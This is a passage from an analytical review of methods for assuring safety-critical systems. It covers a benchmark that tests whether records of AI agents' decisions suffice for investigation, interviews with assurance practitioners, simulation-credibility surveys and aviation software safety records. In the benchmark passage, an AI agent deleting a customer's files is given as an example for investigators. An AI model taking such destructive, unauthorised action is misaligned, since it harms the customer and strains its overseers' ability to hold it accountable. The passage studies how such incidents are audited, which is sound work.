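To measure accuracy, researchers need cases with a known right verdict. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) builds such cases from records of decisions by AI agents. If an agent deletes a customer's files, for example, an investigator must establish who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and for what reason. The investigator also needs to know what the agent was allowed to do, what it touched, which version of the model was running and how far the records can be verified.

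The benchmark has 64 invented cases covering eight kinds of record. In eight cases the records are complete. In the other 56, something is missing or contradictory, such as the authorisation or the agent's identity. Several methods then judged whether the records were sufficient:

| The method accepts the records if | Cases accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| There is a log linked to the decision | 56 | 48 |
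| There is a record in a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| There is a signed record or audit entry | 40 | 32 |
| Four familiar types of document are all present | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes a check designed for its type | 8 | 0 |
| Each of the eight properties is established | 8 | 0 |

Solozobov reports that looking for a log leads to wrong acceptance in 75% of all cases. The share of inadequate cases wrongly accepted is more useful to an assessor, and it is 86% (48 of 56). The 75% would fall if the benchmark contained more complete cases, even if the method still accepted the same share of inadequate ones.

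Examining each property and using a good checklist both gave the right verdict every time, so the results don't show that examining each property is better. The property-by-property method also classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. It detected that something was wrong but often misidentified the problem, which would matter to a team trying to fix the gap.

The benchmark's correct answers come from fixed rules. Two mechanical passes through those rules agreed perfectly, but this shows only that the rules work consistently. Human investigators might still disagree with them. The cases are synthetic, so the error rates don't measure how often real assessors accept inadequate records. And because the benchmark doesn't vary the standard of proof with the stakes, it can't show whether criticality makes verdicts more accurate.

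The mistake it measures is still a real risk for the braking team. A signed, correctly formatted report covers 3,000 encounters without a miss, but that is about a tenth of the evidence the limit requires.

### What practitioners rely on

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases, which include safety cases. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries including cars, defence and aviation.

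| Answer | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Had used review by peers or independent experts | 19 |
| Had looked for defeaters | 12 |
| Had compared the case with a checklist | 9 |
| Had calculated confidence for a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative opinion of such calculations | 13 |
| Had used an assessment of confidence to support a decision to deploy | 6 |
| Had seen such assessments help a project | 17 |

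The most concrete evidence of a benefit comes from one participant, whose organisation had already produced safety cases for several releases of its product. When it began searching systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt those safety cases, it found about 25 new problems, roughly 12 of which were hard to fix. That is a good reason to search for defeaters, although one person's recollection can't show how much safer the product became. Participants also complained that there is no clear rule for when to stop searching.

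Nine participants worried that different practitioners would reach different results, and one thought people trusted peer review too much. More surprisingly, only six described using an assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system, while fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers and other interested people. If this is typical, many assessments of confidence influence deployment decisions less than their authors might hope.

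Diemert and colleagues recruited interviewees through their professional networks, and people who do this work for a living have some reason to believe it is useful. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what practitioners do than of whether their methods work.

A survey by prostep ivip, an association of manufacturers, software suppliers and researchers, has a similar limitation. In *Guard Rails for "Simulation Credibility Standards and Recommendation"* (2024), the association describes asking engineers whether industry needed a quality standard for simulations, including classes of criticality. It received 29 questionnaires from 21 companies and concluded that it should aim for an international recommendation alongside binding standards for each industry. The questions covered what kind of standard companies wanted and whether they would help write it, but not whether companies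 that already use criticality classes make better decisions.

The paper also illustrates why a common standard might help. It makes a simulation's criticality depend partly on how accurate and trustworthy the model is, whereas NASA keeps the two separate. Under a definition like prostep's, a team could be tempted to rate a model as less critical because it trusts the model.

Progress has been slow. prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) reports that it was still undecided which organisations would write the standard. It also says that many decision-makers still rely on physical tests when useful simulation results are available, partly because companies lack clear criteria for judging those results.

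### Early tests of a third-party assessment

Kim and colleagues tried their prototype for outside assessors on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a tool that labelled business documents at a large company, and seven about a system that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

The assessment found that the company had built the document tool largely because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. The company had not adequately consulted the intended users, and it never deployed the tool. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. Accuracy tests alone could easily miss these problems.

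However, the first project had already been shut down, and the researchers used what they learned from it to design the prototype's rating scale. Finding problems in that project is therefore weak evidence that the method would detect them in advance. The researchers also collected no data, models or performance results from either system, so they tested the method's questions about process but not its checks on outcomes.

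Six experts heard a ten-minute presentation and generally thought the method was sound and usable. Three of them warned of possible errors, including inconsistent judgements between assessors. One of the three could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for an outside assessment. The prototype gives its categories equal weight, so even a larger trial wouldn't show whether tying effort to criticality helps.

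### The safety record of aircraft software

Aviation has the most impressive safety record of any field that uses assurance levels. When JATR reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years.

We would expect this if the levels work, but other explanations are also plausible. Airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and regular maintenance, and manufacturers correct designs after accidents. No comparable fleet has software that was developed without levels.

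The record also depends on which accidents count as software accidents. The clean record Bloomfield and Rushby report for software verification excludes the 737 MAX crashes, although software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in both. Verified code can therefore have a very good record even when there are serious mistakes in the requirements and ratings.

Comparing the levels with each other would be misleading too, because engineers assign the highest level to the most dangerous software. Suppose Level A software fails once in 100 million hours and every failure is fatal, while Level C software fails once in a million hours but only one failure in 1,000 is fatal. Level A software would then cause ten times as many fatal accidents per hour, even though it fails one-hundredth as often.

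### How to test whether a standard works

The last check is the most important and the hardest to carry out. If a new standard halved the rate of fatal crashes from one in 3 million flights to one in 6 million, researchers would need about 140 million flights under each standard to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would expect nearly 50 fatal crashes under the old standard. If the new standard affected only crashes caused by software, they would need far more flights. Faults discovered after release and near misses, such as the flight before the Indonesian crash, are more common, so researchers could use them to get an answer sooner, provided that companies record them in the same way.

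An experiment could test more directly whether effort should follow criticality. Researchers could give several teams the same budget and the same model, with known faults hidden in it. Suppose the model has ten parts, two of them critical, with five faults in each. Teams that spread their effort evenly might find 60% of the faults everywhere, or 30 in total. Teams that concentrate on the critical parts might find 90% of the faults there and 40% elsewhere, or 25 in total. But they would leave only one fault in the critical parts, compared with four for the other teams. The researchers would therefore have to weight each remaining fault by the harm it could do.

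They could also deliberately give some teams a rating that is too low, to see whether anything later in the process leads those teams to question it.
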